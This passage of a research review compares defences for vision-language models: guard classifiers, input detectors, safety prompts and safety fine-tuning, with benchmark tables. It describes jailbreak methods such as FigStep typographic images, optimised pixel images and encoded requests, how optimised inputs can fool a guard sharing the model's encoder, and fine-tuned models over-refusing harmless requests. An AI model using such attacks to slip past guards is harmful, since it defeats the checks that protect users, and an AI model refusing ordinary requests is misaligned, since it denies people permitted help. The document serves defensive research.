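| Llama Guard 3 Vision, answers | 96.1% | 91.6% | 93.8% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o, answers | 57.9% | 78.8% | 66.7% | 24.3% |

GPT-4o sometimes refused to classify an example, and Chi and colleagues counted each refusal as "unsafe", so its reported false positive rates are probably too high.

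Llama Guard 3 Vision missed 38% of harmful requests but only 8% of harmful answers. Chi and colleagues attribute the difference to ambiguous requests. If a user sends a picture of several objects and asks "how do I buy this", the request may be safe or unsafe depending on which object the user means. The answer usually resolves the ambiguity, so they recommend checking the answer in such cases.

### Harm that a text-only guard cannot see

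A text-only guard would do worse on these requests because it never receives the picture. In a FigStep attack, it receives only the harmless typed instruction and has nothing to flag. MSSBench pairs the same request with a safe scene and an unsafe one, so a text-only guard that always gives the same verdict on the same words will misjudge exactly one scene in every pair, whatever its threshold.

The same guard can still help if it checks the model's answer, but it would miss an answer that is dangerous only in context, such as MSSBench's example of golf-swing advice in a crowded room.

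Text-only guards look even worse in a widely visible set of scores from *GuardReasoner-VL* (Liu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), but those scores are probably placeholders for "not applicable". The paper lists an F1 of exactly zero for every text-only guard on every test with images, even on a test of answers, which are plain text that those guards can read. A later paper by Zhu and colleagues leaves the corresponding cells blank.

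Software can also leave developers without an image check. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *llama guard* describes a library component that supports only the text versions of Llama Guard 3. The newer Llama Guard 4 is deliberately excluded, partly because the component's interface accepts only text. A developer who puts this component in front of a VLM therefore gets no check on the images.

### Llama Guard 4

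Llama Guard 4 replaced Meta's separate text and image guards with a single 12-billion-parameter model. Meta built it from Llama 4 Scout, a VLM in which many layers contain one shared block and sixteen specialised ones. According to the guard's model card, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the developers kept only the shared block in each of these layers and then trained the smaller model to classify. They used data from both earlier guards, plus new examples in several languages and others with two to five images. About three quarters of the training data was text only.

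In Meta's in-house test on model answers, the guard flagged 69% of the harmful answers in English text, 61% in conversations with several images and 41% in conversations with a single image. The false positive rate was between 9% and 11% in all three cases. The single-image recall was still 10 percentage points higher than that of Llama Guard 3 Vision.

That comparison implies a recall of only 31% for Llama Guard 3 Vision, which had reached 91.6% on the same task in the test by Chi and colleagues. Its F1 score was about 30% in the newer test and 93.8% in the earlier one. Meta gave each category of harm equal weight when averaging the newer results, but no weighting of the earlier results could bring the average F1 down to 30%, because the guard's lowest score in any category was 69.8%, for child exploitation. The newer test must contain much harder cases or label them differently.

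The guard also has limits that the scores do not reflect. Meta's developer guide, *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, recommends English for the text part of a prompt with images and states that the guard does not support AI-generated pictures. Most of the pictures in Ding and colleagues' Multi-Image Safety tests came from an image generator, and attackers can use the same tools.

### GuardReasoner-VL

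GuardReasoner-VL writes out its reasoning before labeling both the request and the answer, whereas Llama Guard gives a verdict without an explanation. Liu and colleagues built GuardReasoner-VL from the open-weight VLM Qwen2.5-VL, in versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

The training set has about 123,000 samples. Roughly 64,000 are text only, 46,000 combine text with an image and 13,000 are images only. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o each sample with its correct labels and had it write the reasoning steps that lead to those labels, producing about 631,000 steps in all. The guard first learned to imitate this reasoning.

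The guard then went through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights according to rewards for its own outputs. The researchers ran the guard four times on each training sample and kept those it got wrong every time. They also joined pairs of these samples, text with text and image with image, and labelled the result harmful if either half was. These combinations train the guard to find harmful content inside mostly harmless material.

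The reward for an output is:

r = (r_safety − 1) / min(l, β)²

Here r_safety is 1 if both labels are right, 0.5 if one is, and 0 if neither is or the format is wrong. The length of the reasoning, l, ranges from 0 to 1, and β caps how much length can count. A fully correct output gets a reward of zero at any length, while a wrong one gets a penalty that shrinks as the reasoning gets longer, up to the cap. Training therefore encourages the guard to reason longer about cases it tends to get wrong. The 7B version produces 208 tokens on average, while Llama Guard needs only a few.

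The researchers also trained versions of the guard on parts of the data. Training with the reasoning steps gave better results than labels alone, and each type of input contributed to the final accuracy. Training on images alone made the guard worse at judging text, so image-only data is useful only when mixed with the other types.

### Accuracy by type of input

The next table gives F1 scores for request checks. When a paper used several image-based tests of the same type, the table shows the lowest and highest scores.

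| Guard | Tested by | Text only | Image and text | Image only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Liu and colleagues | 67.2% | 54.9% | 0.5% |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | Liu and colleagues | 79.9% | 85.6% | 70.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Zhu and colleagues | 62.8% | 36.5–48.6% | 3.9–40.7% |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | Zhu and colleagues | 80.0% | 74.4–77.4% | 70.1–77.9% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | Zhu and colleagues | 82.0% | 92.6–99.6% | 71.1–81.7% |

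GuardReasoner-Omni is a newer guard that also handles video and audio. The two Llama Guards score low on the image-only tests partly because, as Meta warns, neither is meant to classify images alone. They look for requests and answers that would enable harm, whereas the image-only tests include hateful memes and pictures of unsafe objects, which may break a rule about images without containing a request.

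The same problem affects the other columns to a lesser degree. Meta declined to publish comparisons with competing guards because each follows a different safety policy. A guard that applies its own policy correctly loses points wherever the test's labels follow a different policy.

GuardReasoner-VL also had an advantage in its own developers' tests. The image-only test was a held-out fifth of the data collection that supplied its training images, and the guard had trained on the training set of SPA-VL, the image-and-text test. Zhu and colleagues ran a larger version of the SPA-VL test and measured an F1 of 77.4% for the same guard, compared with 85.6% in the developers' test. The two papers share several authors, so the lower score didn't come from a rival group.

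GuardReasoner-Omni's 99.6% has the same weakness because its training data included SPA-VL. HoliSafe, another image-and-text test, allows a fairer comparison because neither developer lists it as training data. On HoliSafe, GuardReasoner-Omni had an F1 of 92.6%, GuardReasoner-VL 74.4% and Llama Guard 4 36.5%. The ranking stays the same, which is reasonable evidence that the two reasoning guards are better at this kind of input.

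These tests do not support the claim that answers are easier to judge than requests. In Zhu and colleagues' results on SPA-VL, every guard scored on both tasks did worse on answers, except the general-purpose model Qwen3-Omni. GuardReasoner-VL 7B, for example, had an F1 score of 77.4% on requests and 63.4% on answers. F1 depends on the proportion of harmful cases, which may differ between the two tasks and could explain part of the gap. Still, the large advantage that Chi and colleagues found for answer checks may not hold on other data.

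### Preprocessing that looks for fragile inputs

CIDER and JailGuard are detectors that look for signs of manipulation in the input. Both rely on optimised attacks being so precisely tuned that small changes to the input tend to stop them from working.

CIDER targets images whose pixels an algorithm has adjusted. It removes noise from the image and compares the original with the cleaned version. An encoder turns the typed question and both images into embeddings, and CIDER measures how far the similarity between image and question has shifted:

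shift = cos(e(x), e(q)) − cos(e(D(x)), e(q))

In this simplified notation, x is the image, q the question, D the denoiser and e the encoder. Optimising an image for an attack tends to push its embedding towards that of the harmful question, and denoising partly reverses this. An ordinary photograph's similarity to the question should stay about the same after denoising. A change larger than a set threshold suggests an attack, and the system refuses the request.

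CIDER checks for tampering with the pixels, not for harmful content, so it is unlikely to detect FigStep. Denoising leaves the letters in the image as legible as before, so the similarity barely changes. It also barely changes for an unaltered photograph that illustrates a harmful request.

JailGuard works without information about what the tampering looks like. It makes several altered copies of the input, for example by blurring or rotating the image or changing some words, and sends each copy to the VLM. It then measures how much the answers differ and flags the input if the difference is large. If the answers to an ordinary question about a dog all mention the dog, JailGuard lets the request through. With a fragile jailbreak, some copies still get a harmful answer and others get a refusal.

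JailGuard is designed to detect attacks through both text and images, so it covers more than CIDER. But it works only if the attack fails on at least some of the altered copies. Large printed text usually remains readable after a slight blur, and a photograph of a weapon still shows a weapon after a small rotation. If the VLM complies with every copy, the answers agree and JailGuard does not flag the input. An open-ended harmless question can cause a false alarm because good answers to it vary.

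### Preprocessing that relies on the VLM's own judgement

AdaShield, ECSO and SHIELD address the attacks that the two detectors tend to miss. They rely on the VLM recognising the harm when it is told to look for it or receives the content in a more suitable form.

AdaShield adds a prompt instructing the model to check the image for harmful text or content before following the user's instruction, and to refuse if it finds any. In the adaptive version, a second language model improves the wording using attacks that succeeded, and the system picks a suitable prompt for each new request. AdaShield targets what its developers call structure-based attacks, in which the image contains harmful text or illustrates the request. It relies on the model to examine the image and does not inspect the pixels itself. An optimised image that already overrides the model's trained refusals may also override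 the added instruction, and a model that reads the image badly will miss the harm.

ECSO has the model answer first, then prompts it to judge whether its own answer is harmful. If the model judges the answer harmless, the user receives it. Otherwise the model writes a caption that keeps the parts of the image relevant to the question, then answers again using only the caption and the question. The model can then refuse as it would a harmful text request. This can work against both FigStep and illustrative pictures, because a good caption includes the written request or names the dangerous object.

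ECSO replaces the image with a caption only if the model judges its own answer harmful, so it can fail when the model does not recognise the harm. It also depends on how well the language model refuses harmful text requests, because replacing the image does not help if the model would comply with the same request in words.

Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025) combine a classifier with a safety prompt in *SHIELD*. They argue that a guard with only two labels treats a mild insult the same as instructions for a serious crime. Their classifier, a general-purpose model such as GPT-5-mini, reads the text and image and assigns one or more of 45 categories. Each category has an action, which is to block the request, redirect it towards safe information or forward it, and instructions on what the model should and should not do. For hacking, the model may explain good security practice but must not provide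 working exploits. If several categories apply, SHIELD uses the strictest action.

SHIELD then puts the instructions and the action in front of the user's input and sends everything to the VLM. Even "block" is therefore only an instruction to refuse, which the VLM may ignore. Ren and colleagues tested five small open-weight VLMs on 100 cases from each of five attack sets and reported consistent improvements. Their own figures are more mixed:

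| Model | ASR before | ASR with SHIELD | Neither harmful nor a refusal, before | With SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 68% | 56% | 17% | 16% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 71% | 52% | 9% | 9% |
| Qwen2-VL | 57% | 60% | 12% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 63% | 61% | 12% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 6% | 12% | 73% | 36% |

SHIELD clearly helped the two LLaVA models, which had no safety training of their own. With SHIELD, Llama 3.2 Vision explicitly refused in 52% of cases, up from 21%, but its attack success rate doubled. Before SHIELD, it had mostly answered with irrelevant or meaningless text, which is useless to an attacker.

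The results also vary by attack. On the set Ren and colleagues use for optimised images, the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5 fell from 37% to zero. On FigStep, the rate for LLaVA-1.5 fell only from 66% to 62%, and it rose for three of the other models, including Qwen2-VL, where it went from 66% to 86%.

Replacing GPT-5-mini with a cheaper classifier changed the success rates by at most a percentage point, so the choice of classifier probably isn't the main bottleneck. LLaVA-1.5 did about as well with one general safety instruction (54%) as with the full system (56%), so the detailed categories seem to add little protection for that model. If the classifier recognises a FigStep request, a system that blocked the request wouldn't depend on the VLM following a safety instruction.

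### Whether a guard shares the VLM's blind spots

A guard that reads images is itself a VLM, so an image that misleads the protected model might mislead the guard too. Meta states that Llama Guard 4 uses the same vision encoder as Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, the models it was mainly built to protect. If an attacker optimises an image to distort that encoder's output, the guard and the protected model may receive the same distorted embeddings. A developer could reduce this risk by choosing a guard with a different encoder.

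However, a guard only has to classify the user's instructions, including any written in an image, while the protected VLM has to follow them. The VLM may read a FigStep image correctly and still comply because most of its training rewarded compliance, whereas the guard was not trained to carry out requests.

The training data differ too. GuardReasoner-VL 7B started as Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which Liu and colleagues also tested as a guard by prompting it to classify. The original model's F1 for requests was 66.0% with images and text and 43.9% with images alone. Guard training raised these scores to 85.6% and 70.8%. Some of that gain comes from learning how these particular datasets label harm, but the scores still show that two models with the same origin can differ a great deal in what they flag.

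A guard's largest advantage is that it can check the finished answer, where harmful text remains readable however the image has been altered. Chi and colleagues attacked Llama Guard 3 Vision, using its weights to optimise images that would make it label harmful content as safe. With pixel changes of at most 8 out of 255, the share of harmful requests that passed the request check rose from 21% to 70%. The share of harmful answers that passed the answer check rose only from 6% to 22%, and to 27% when the attackers could change the image without limit.

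An attacker who controls the answer's text can defeat the answer check more often. When the researchers attached an optimised string to the harmful answers, 75% passed. In practice, the attacker would have to make the protected VLM write that exact string, which is much harder than uploading a picture. So the objection is strongest against request checks that use the same encoder as the VLM, and considerably weaker against answer checks.

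### From benchmark scores to real traffic

Test sets contain a far higher proportion of harmful content than most services are likely to receive. About 30% of the answers in Chi and colleagues' test were harmful, judging by the precision, recall and false positive rates they report. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* lists harmful shares from 32% to 67% in an internal test of ShieldGemma 2, a guard for images, with about 500 synthetic examples per policy.

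A guard's precision is higher on a benchmark with a large share of harmful cases than it would be in use. Suppose a service produces a million answers, of which 1,000 are harmful, and Llama Guard 3 Vision keeps its measured recall of 91.6% and false positive rate of 1.6%. It would block 916 harmful answers and about 16,000 harmless ones. Only 5% of the blocked answers would be harmful, compared with 96.1% on the benchmark. At its measured rates for single images, Llama Guard 4 would block 410 harmful answers and about 90,000 harmless ones.

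Guards could wrongly block far fewer answers in real use than in benchmarks, which often include harmless cases that resemble harmful ones, whereas most users ask about receipts, homework and holiday photographs. Recall could also be higher or lower, depending on which kinds of harm people attempt. Llama Guard 3 Vision's F1 was 99.5% for weapons of mass destruction and 69.8% for child exploitation, so two services with different users could get quite different protection from the same guard.

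F1 is a poor guide to these effects because it leaves out the harmless requests that a guard correctly lets through. In the test by Chi and colleagues, GPT-4o mini wrongly flagged 68% of harmless requests and still had an F1 of 64.3%, only nine points below Llama Guard 3 Vision. Developers can use F1 to compare guards on the same test under the same policy. To set the threshold, they need recall and false positive rates from a labelled sample of their own service's traffic, measured separately for text-only, image-and-text and image-only requests.

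## Direct comparisons on the same attacks

Few studies have compared fine-tuning and external safeguards against the same attacks on the same model, and those covered here mostly use models from 2023 and 2024. In these tests, fine-tuning on VLGuard stops the widest range of attacks, but partly by making the model too quick to refuse, so it also rejects harmless requests. A safety prompt often does better against pictures that contain or illustrate the harmful request.

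### MMJ-Bench

Weng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *MMJ-Bench*, ran six attacks on six open-weight VLMs, both undefended and with each of four defences. Only safety fine-tuning on VLGuard, with 5,000 ordinary examples mixed in, changed the weights. The other three defences were CIDER, which compares an image with a denoised copy; JailGuard, which compares the answers to altered copies of the input; and AdaShield, which adds a safety prompt.

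All the attacks used the same 200 harmful requests. FigStep, the MM-SafetyBench attack and HADES put harmful text or illustrations in the picture, and HADES also optimises some pixels. VisualAdv, ImgJP and AttackVLM rely on optimised pixels alone. Weng and colleagues tried VisualAdv with two different limits on the pixel changes and with no limit.

The researchers fine-tuned only four of the six models on VLGuard, so their published averages cover four models for VLGuard and six for the other defences. The averages below, calculated from their results for each model, cover only the four models tested with every defence: LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6, Qwen-VL and MiniGPT-4 7B. The researchers tested CIDER only on optimised pixels and AdaShield only on the other attacks.

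| Attack (ASR) | No defence | VLGuard | AdaShield, adaptive | CIDER | JailGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 31.3% | 8.5% | 0.6% | – | 17.8% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 25.3% | 7.5% | 1.7% | – | 15.3% |
| HADES | 27.0% | 2.9% | 1.2% | – | 16.4% |
| VisualAdv, limit 16 | 33.1% | 2.6% | – | 3.9% | 23.1% |
| VisualAdv, limit 64 | 32.0% | 3.6% | – | 9.1% | 23.4% |
| VisualAdv, no limit | 32.1% | 2.6% | – | 3.3% | 23.3% |
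| ImgJP | 37.4% | 2.3% | – | 2.8% | 22.4% |
| AttackVLM | 34.8% | 0.8% | – | – | 20.5% |

VLGuard is among the two best defences against every attack, as Weng and colleagues also concluded. However, they ranked CIDER first against ImgJP and two versions of VisualAdv, and VLGuard first against HADES. On the four shared models, the order of the two defences is reversed for each of these attacks. The published ranking uses the average fall in attack success rate, and CIDER's average includes two models that started with high success rates and never received VLGuard training. Most of the gaps between VLGuard and CIDER are about a percentage point, so neither ranking means much.

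AdaShield's lead on FigStep comes almost entirely from Qwen-VL. VLGuard reduced the ASR of every attack to zero on both LLaVA models, but on Qwen-VL it reduced FigStep's ASR only from 42% to 33% and the MM-SafetyBench attack's from 27% to 25%. AdaShield reduced them to 0% and 1.1%. Weng and colleagues do not explain why VLGuard did so badly on Qwen-VL. The problem doesn't seem to affect Qwen models in general, because Ding and colleagues reduced FigStep's ASR to zero on the later Qwen2-VL with the same dataset. The original Qwen-VL may have needed different training settings or more than the single pass through the data it received.

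JailGuard was the weakest defence overall, and it tends to help least on the most vulnerable models. It works only if the model refuses some of the altered copies, and Weng and colleagues suggest that this makes it depend on the model's existing safety training. It flagged 79.5% of FigStep attempts on Qwen-VL, which had the lowest average ASR before any defence, but only 26.5% on LLaVA-1.5.

### Optimised images made on another model

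VLGuard's perfect score against ImgJP on LLaVA-1.5 seems to contradict the 88% ASR that Yin and colleagues measured for the same attack on a VLGuard-trained LLaVA-1.5 7B. The results probably differ because Yin and colleagues optimised each image using the weights of the model under attack, while Weng and colleagues optimised their images on models from the MiniGPT family and then showed them to the other VLMs.

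The optimised images seem to have lost most of their effect in the transfer. Averaged over the six undefended models, harmful requests succeeded 22.6% of the time without an image, and adding a blank image raised this to 39.9%. Optimised images gave about the same result as the blank one, with success rates between 36.5% and 42.1% depending on the attack.

These tests therefore mostly measure whether a model refuses an openly harmful typed request when it comes with a picture, which is what VLGuard trains models to do. The good results are relevant to a hosted model, whose attackers also have to make their images elsewhere, but they are weak evidence about an open-weight model, where an attacker can do what Yin and colleagues did.

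### Usefulness on ordinary tasks

Weng and colleagues also ran MM-Vet, the general test of questions about images, with each defence in place. The scores range from 0 to 1:

| Model | No defence | VLGuard | AdaShield, adaptive | CIDER | JailGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.306 | 0.307 | 0.152 | 0.191 | 0.285 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 0.305 | 0.333 | 0.372 | 0.262 | 0.298 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.492 | 0.504 | 0.495 | 0.292 | 0.246 |
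| InstructBLIP | 0.261 | – | 0.299 | 0.127 | 0.179 |
| MiniGPT-4 7B | 0.227 | 0.202 | 0.203 | 0.130 | 0.044 |
| MiniGPT-4 13B | 0.197 | – | 0.247 | 0.161 | 0.049 |

The two detectors lowered every model's score. JailGuard halved Qwen-VL's score and cut MiniGPT-4 7B's by four fifths. Weng and colleagues attribute the drops to the detectors mistaking ordinary questions for jailbreaks. The version of JailGuard they used rotates the image by up to 180 degrees, which can easily change a model's answer to a harmless question about text or positions.

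The paper describes AdaShield's effect on usefulness as minimal to positive. That fits five of the models, including Qwen-VL, which showed no measurable loss. On LLaVA-1.5, however, AdaShield brought attack success rates close to zero but also halved the model's usefulness score.

VLGuard hardly changed the scores of the four models that received it, though a general test like MM-Vet can miss over-refusal.

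### More refusal or better judgement

Long and colleagues looked directly at harmless requests to test whether a defence makes a model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or just more inclined to refuse. They showed LLaVA-1.5 13B a request, asked it to choose between complying and refusing, and recorded the probability it gave to refusing. They asked twice, with the options swapped, and averaged the results to cancel out any preference for one answer option.

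They then calculated two measures. In simplified notation, for a defence d:

mean shift = average p(refuse with d) − average p(refuse without d)

distance change = D(H_d, B_d) − D(H, B)

The researchers calculate the mean shift separately for harmful and harmless requests. H and B are the distributions of refusal probabilities for harmful and harmless (benign) requests without the defence, and H_d and B_d are the corresponding distributions with it. D measures how far apart two distributions are.

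Suppose a model's average refusal probability is 20% for harmful requests and 10% for harmless ones. If a defence raises these to 60% and 50%, both averages rise by 40 points and the two groups stay about as far apart as before. Long and colleagues call this a safety shift. They use the term harmfulness discrimination when a defence moves the groups further apart, for example by changing the averages to 40% and 5%.

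Safety fine-tuning and safety prompts both mainly produced a safety shift, although only fine-tuning changes the weights. Adding a caption or a statement of the user's apparent intent to the request improved discrimination. Random noise had little effect on either measure. The same broad pattern held in three newer VLMs, including Qwen2-VL and Pixtral.

They also let the models answer normally. The next table shows the share of harmful requests blocked and harmless requests answered for LLaVA-1.5 7B. MOSSBench is the harder test for over-refusal because its harmless requests look alarming.

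| Defence | MM-SafetyBench: blocked | Answered | MOSSBench: blocked | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 98% | 14% | 97% |
| Fine-tuning on SPA-VL and ordinary data | 20% | 95% | 50% | 88% |
| Demonstrations in the prompt | 15% | 97% | 37% | 95% |
| That fine-tuning plus demonstrations | 60% | 90% | 65% | 77% |
| Caption in place of the image | 16% | 95% | 34% | 94% |
| Caption in place of the image, plus a safety prompt | 96% | 25% | 93% | 16% |
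| Fine-tuning on VLGuard alone | 100% | 9% | 90% | 21% |
| Fine-tuning on VLGuard and ordinary data | 97% | 43% | 76% | 58% |

The demonstrations are six example exchanges, half of which show the model refusing a harmful request. Combining them with fine-tuning blocked far more of the harmful requests in MM-SafetyBench than either method did alone, and the share of harmless requests answered stayed at 90%. The benefit was smaller on MOSSBench, where adding demonstrations to the fine-tuned model blocked another 15% of harmful requests but left another 11% of harmless ones unanswered.

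As with MSSBench's paired scores, refusing at random would average 50% across the two columns for each benchmark. The model fine-tuned on VLGuard alone averages 55% on MM-SafetyBench, so its perfect blocking score came almost entirely from refusing nearly everything. Adding 5,000 ordinary examples raised the average to 70%, which is much better than chance, but the model still refused more than half of the harmless requests.

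The fine-tuning data also affects which attacks a model stops. On JailBreakV, the 7B model blocked 9% of FigStep attempts both before and after fine-tuning on SPA-VL. In Weng and colleagues' test, fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 7B on VLGuard cut the same attack's success rate to zero. SPA-VL's answers tend to discuss safety issues, whereas most of VLGuard's refuse outright. The result of comparing fine-tuning with a guard may therefore depend on which dataset the researchers chose.

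There are two reasons to be cautious about Long and colleagues' conclusions. First, a model's stated choice to refuse doesn't reliably predict whether it will refuse in practice. When the researchers ranked the defences by blocking rate, once using stated choices and once using actual responses, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.59. For example, adding a caption improved discrimination but raised the 7B model's actual blocking rate on MM-SafetyBench only from 6% to 9%. Second, the study left out external classifiers such as Llama Guard, so it compares fine-tuning only with prompts and captions.

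### Whether near-perfect scores reflect over-refusal

Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024) observed in *The VLLM Safety Paradox* that VLMs seemed both easy to attack and easy to defend. VLGuard and AdaShield, both fairly simple methods, had cut several attack success rates to zero or nearly zero. The researchers suspected that the benchmarks were incomplete, so they gave defended models two kinds of harmless input.

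In one test, Guo and colleagues asked models to describe a picture labelled safe in VLGuard. In the other, they gave the models MM-SafetyBench questions as text, sometimes with a blank image, using the benchmark's versions with the harmful wording removed. Models with either defence often refused both kinds of input. Some of the text questions made no sense without their original pictures, so refusing them could be reasonable, and Guo and colleagues mainly looked at how much the refusal rate changed. The description test does not have this problem, so it is stronger evidence of over-refusal.

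This doesn't contradict VLGuard's good MM-Vet scores in Weng and colleagues' test. VLGuard's safe pictures come from the same collection as its harmful ones and may resemble them more than MM-Vet's pictures do. A model can answer ordinary questions well and still refuse whenever a picture resembles those in its safety training.

Over-refusal explains only part of the near-perfect scores. In Long and colleagues' test, VLGuard with ordinary data did clearly better than random refusal. Guo and colleagues also found that the defences worked on attack datasets their developers hadn't trained on. The models had learned something about harm, but much less than an ASR of zero suggests.

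Guo and colleagues also found a problem with counting an answer as safe if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry", as many papers do. They told three VLMs to answer each question and then say "I'm sorry". The ASR on FigStep fell to almost zero, although the instruction did nothing to stop the models from answering. On the harmless MM-Vet questions, the same scoring rule counted all of InternVL2's answers as refusals, yet the model's accuracy dropped only slightly.

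They then compared this keyword rule with the verdicts of Llama Guard, using a standard measure of agreement called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often the two methods agreed and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Most values were near zero or negative. When nearly all the answers fall into one category, κ can be low even if the two methods usually agree, so these values may exaggerate the disagreement. But the "I'm sorry" experiment shows that the keyword rule can be badly wrong.

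### A text-only model as the guard

Guo and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with an external safeguard. In their LLM-Pipeline, a text-only language model screens each request first. If it flags the request as harmful, the system refuses. Otherwise the request goes to the VLM, whose weights stay the same. The language model needs no special training as a guard, because the method relies on the refusals it already learned.

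One test compared two LLaVA-1.5 models using the pipeline with versions fine-tuned on VLGuard. It paired safe pictures with either harmless or harmful questions. The fine-tuned versions became noticeably less helpful on the harmless questions, and the pipeline balanced safety and helpfulness better. Fine-tuning had an advantage in this test because the questions came from the same dataset as its training examples.

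However, this test suits a text-only guard because the pictures were safe and the harm was always in the typed question. When questions also required the picture, the language models often missed the harm unless another VLM supplied a caption. With captions, the ASR on MM-SafetyBench's pictures of text fell from 77.7% to 38.3% for Llama 3.1 8B but barely changed for the 70B version.

With captions, Qwen2.5 14B's measured ASR on VLGuard's safe pictures with harmful questions rose from 11.1% to 79.9%. But when Guo and colleagues read the answers, they found that the model was often still declining, in words that the keyword rule did not match.

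The FigStep results are also hard to interpret. With a prompt that named the type of harm to watch for, Llama 3.1 70B had an attack success rate of 2.8%. Since FigStep's typed instruction is harmless, either the model received the harmful wording that an attacker would hide in the picture, or the prompt made the model refuse for other reasons. In real use, a guard would not know the type of harm in advance.

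Guo and colleagues use the pipeline to argue that the benchmarks leave little room for improvement, since an off-the-shelf language model already does well on them. They do not present the pipeline as a better defence.

### OmniSafeBench-MM

Jia and colleagues ran a much broader comparison, with 13 attacks, 15 defences and 18 models. But their main results do not compare trained-in and external defences on the same model, because they tested the external filters and guards on GPT-4o and safety fine-tuning on LLaVA-1.5. Their safety fine-tuning category also contains only one method, VLGuard, so a single dataset represents that approach.

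The defences faced FigStep and three more elaborate attacks. CS-DJ uses distracting sub-images to draw the model's attention away from the harmful content. MML encodes the request and has the model decode it, while HIMRD splits the harmful intent between picture and text. The table shows most of the results:

| Model and defence (ASR) | CS-DJ | FigStep | MML | HIMRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no added defence | 23.0% | 9.7% | 56.6% | 12.9% |
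| AdaShield, fixed safety prompt | 9.1% | 1.3% | 37.9% | 1.4% |
| ECSO, caption after a harmful answer | 13.2% | 8.3% | 27.5% | 5.7% |
| CIDER | 3.2% | 9.2% | 55.5% | 10.1% |
| JailGuard | 3.1% | 9.1% | 56.1% | 10.1% |
| GuardReasoner-VL, on the request | 19.1% | 8.5% | 55.6% | 3.0% |
| Llama Guard 4, on the request | 21.6% | 9.4% | 55.7% | 1.3% |
| QGuard, on the request | 18.7% | 2.6% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
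| Llama Guard 3, on the answer | 18.4% | 8.5% | 19.9% | 7.6% |
| ShieldLM, on the answer | 21.1% | 9.1% | 56.3% | 7.2% |
| MLLM-Protector, on the answer | 14.9% | 4.6% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5, no defence | 0.0% | 15.5% | 0.7% | 20.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5, VLGuard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% |

No external safeguard was best against all four attacks. Llama Guard 4 stopped most HIMRD attempts but almost none from the other three attacks. CIDER and JailGuard were the best defences against CS-DJ and nearly useless against MML. Jia and colleagues say attack success rates against ShieldLM were consistently low, at about 8% to 21%, but their results show that 56.3% of MML attempts got past it.

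Results on the MML attack give some support for checking the answer as well as the request. Llama Guard 4 hardly affected the attack, while the older Llama Guard 3, checking the answers, reduced its success rate by almost two thirds. But ShieldLM also checked the answers and stopped almost none of the attacks, and QGuard did better than either Llama Guard by checking the request against a series of questions. The choice of guard seems to matter at least as much as whether it checks requests or answers.

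VLGuard did very well against FigStep and HIMRD. LLaVA-1.5 was almost immune to the other two attacks without any defence, so they hardly tested VLGuard. MML's ASR rose by less than one percentage point after fine-tuning, which Jia and colleagues interpret as a possible new weakness. The evidence for this is weak, because the rise is so small and the figures in their text differ from those in their table.

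The other method they tested on LLaVA-1.5, CoCa, reduced HIMRD's success rate to 0.3%. CoCa compares the model's next-word probabilities with and without a safety prompt and amplifies the difference. It doesn't change the model's weights, so it is an external safeguard, though it needs access to the model's internals. On LLaVA-1.5, the only model where they tested both approaches, it did slightly better than training.

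The defence results include only attack success rates, not how often each defence refuses harmless requests. QGuard's 0.1% on MML could come from recognising the hidden request or from blocking anything that looks like a puzzle. VLGuard's perfect blocking looked worse once Long and colleagues counted the harmless requests it refused, so its 0% on FigStep needs the same check.

### Why the rankings change

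Results for FigStep on LLaVA-1.5 without any defence show how much a score depends on the test. Jia and colleagues measured an ASR of 15.5%. On the 7B version, Lu and colleagues measured 36%, Yin and colleagues 40%, and Guo and colleagues 65.6%, while the original VLGuard results give 90.4%. The researchers used different requests and judges, so a defence could seem to halve FigStep's ASR just because its developers took the "before" figure from another paper.

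Weng and colleagues measured the effect of the judge by scoring the same answers with both GPT-4 and a classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark for harmful requests. On Qwen-VL, FigStep's ASR was 85.5% according to GPT-4 and 42% according to the classifier. They explain that VLMs often describe the harmful content of a picture without helping the user carry it out. GPT-4 tended to count such descriptions as harmful, while the classifier checked for an answer to the request. Averaged over the six models, the most successful attack was HADES according to GPT-4, at 54.1%, and ImgJP according to the classifier.

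*MMJ-Bench* scores every defence with the HarmBench classifier. If GPT-4 were the judge instead, VLGuard's outright refusals should still count as safe, but a defence that still lets the model describe harmful pictures would score worse.

An attack can also fail because the model can't interpret it. Given FigStep prompts, InstructBLIP repeated the text in the picture, and MiniGPT-4 replied that it could not generate images. Weng and colleagues warn that low success rates on such models don't indicate good safety training. The problem is greater with MML, because the model has to decode the request before it can comply. MML's ASR was 0.3% on DeepSeek-VL2 but 54.7% on Gemma 3 and 56.6% on GPT-4o. A more capable model may therefore be open to attacks that never worked on LLaVA-1.5, and VLGuard's results on LLaVA-1.5 don't show whether fine-tuning would stop them.

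Evidence on newer systems is growing faster for guards than for fine-tuning. *Omni-UBench* (2026) compares guards for models that accept text, images, audio and video, and warns that existing defences do not generalise to mixed inputs. It scores the guards on utility and reliability as well as safety, so a guard could not rank first just by blocking everything.

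## What each defence costs in computing, delay and wrongly blocked requests

On a busy service, a guard can use more computing within hours than fine-tuning a small model takes. Neither uses much computing when the models are small, though, and the provider may care more about the harmless requests that a defence blocks.

### What training costs before release

Safety fine-tuning first requires a dataset. To build VLGuard, Zong and colleagues took 2,000 images from existing collections and had a GPT-4 model with vision write the instructions and answers. Anyone can now reuse the dataset without paying to create it again.

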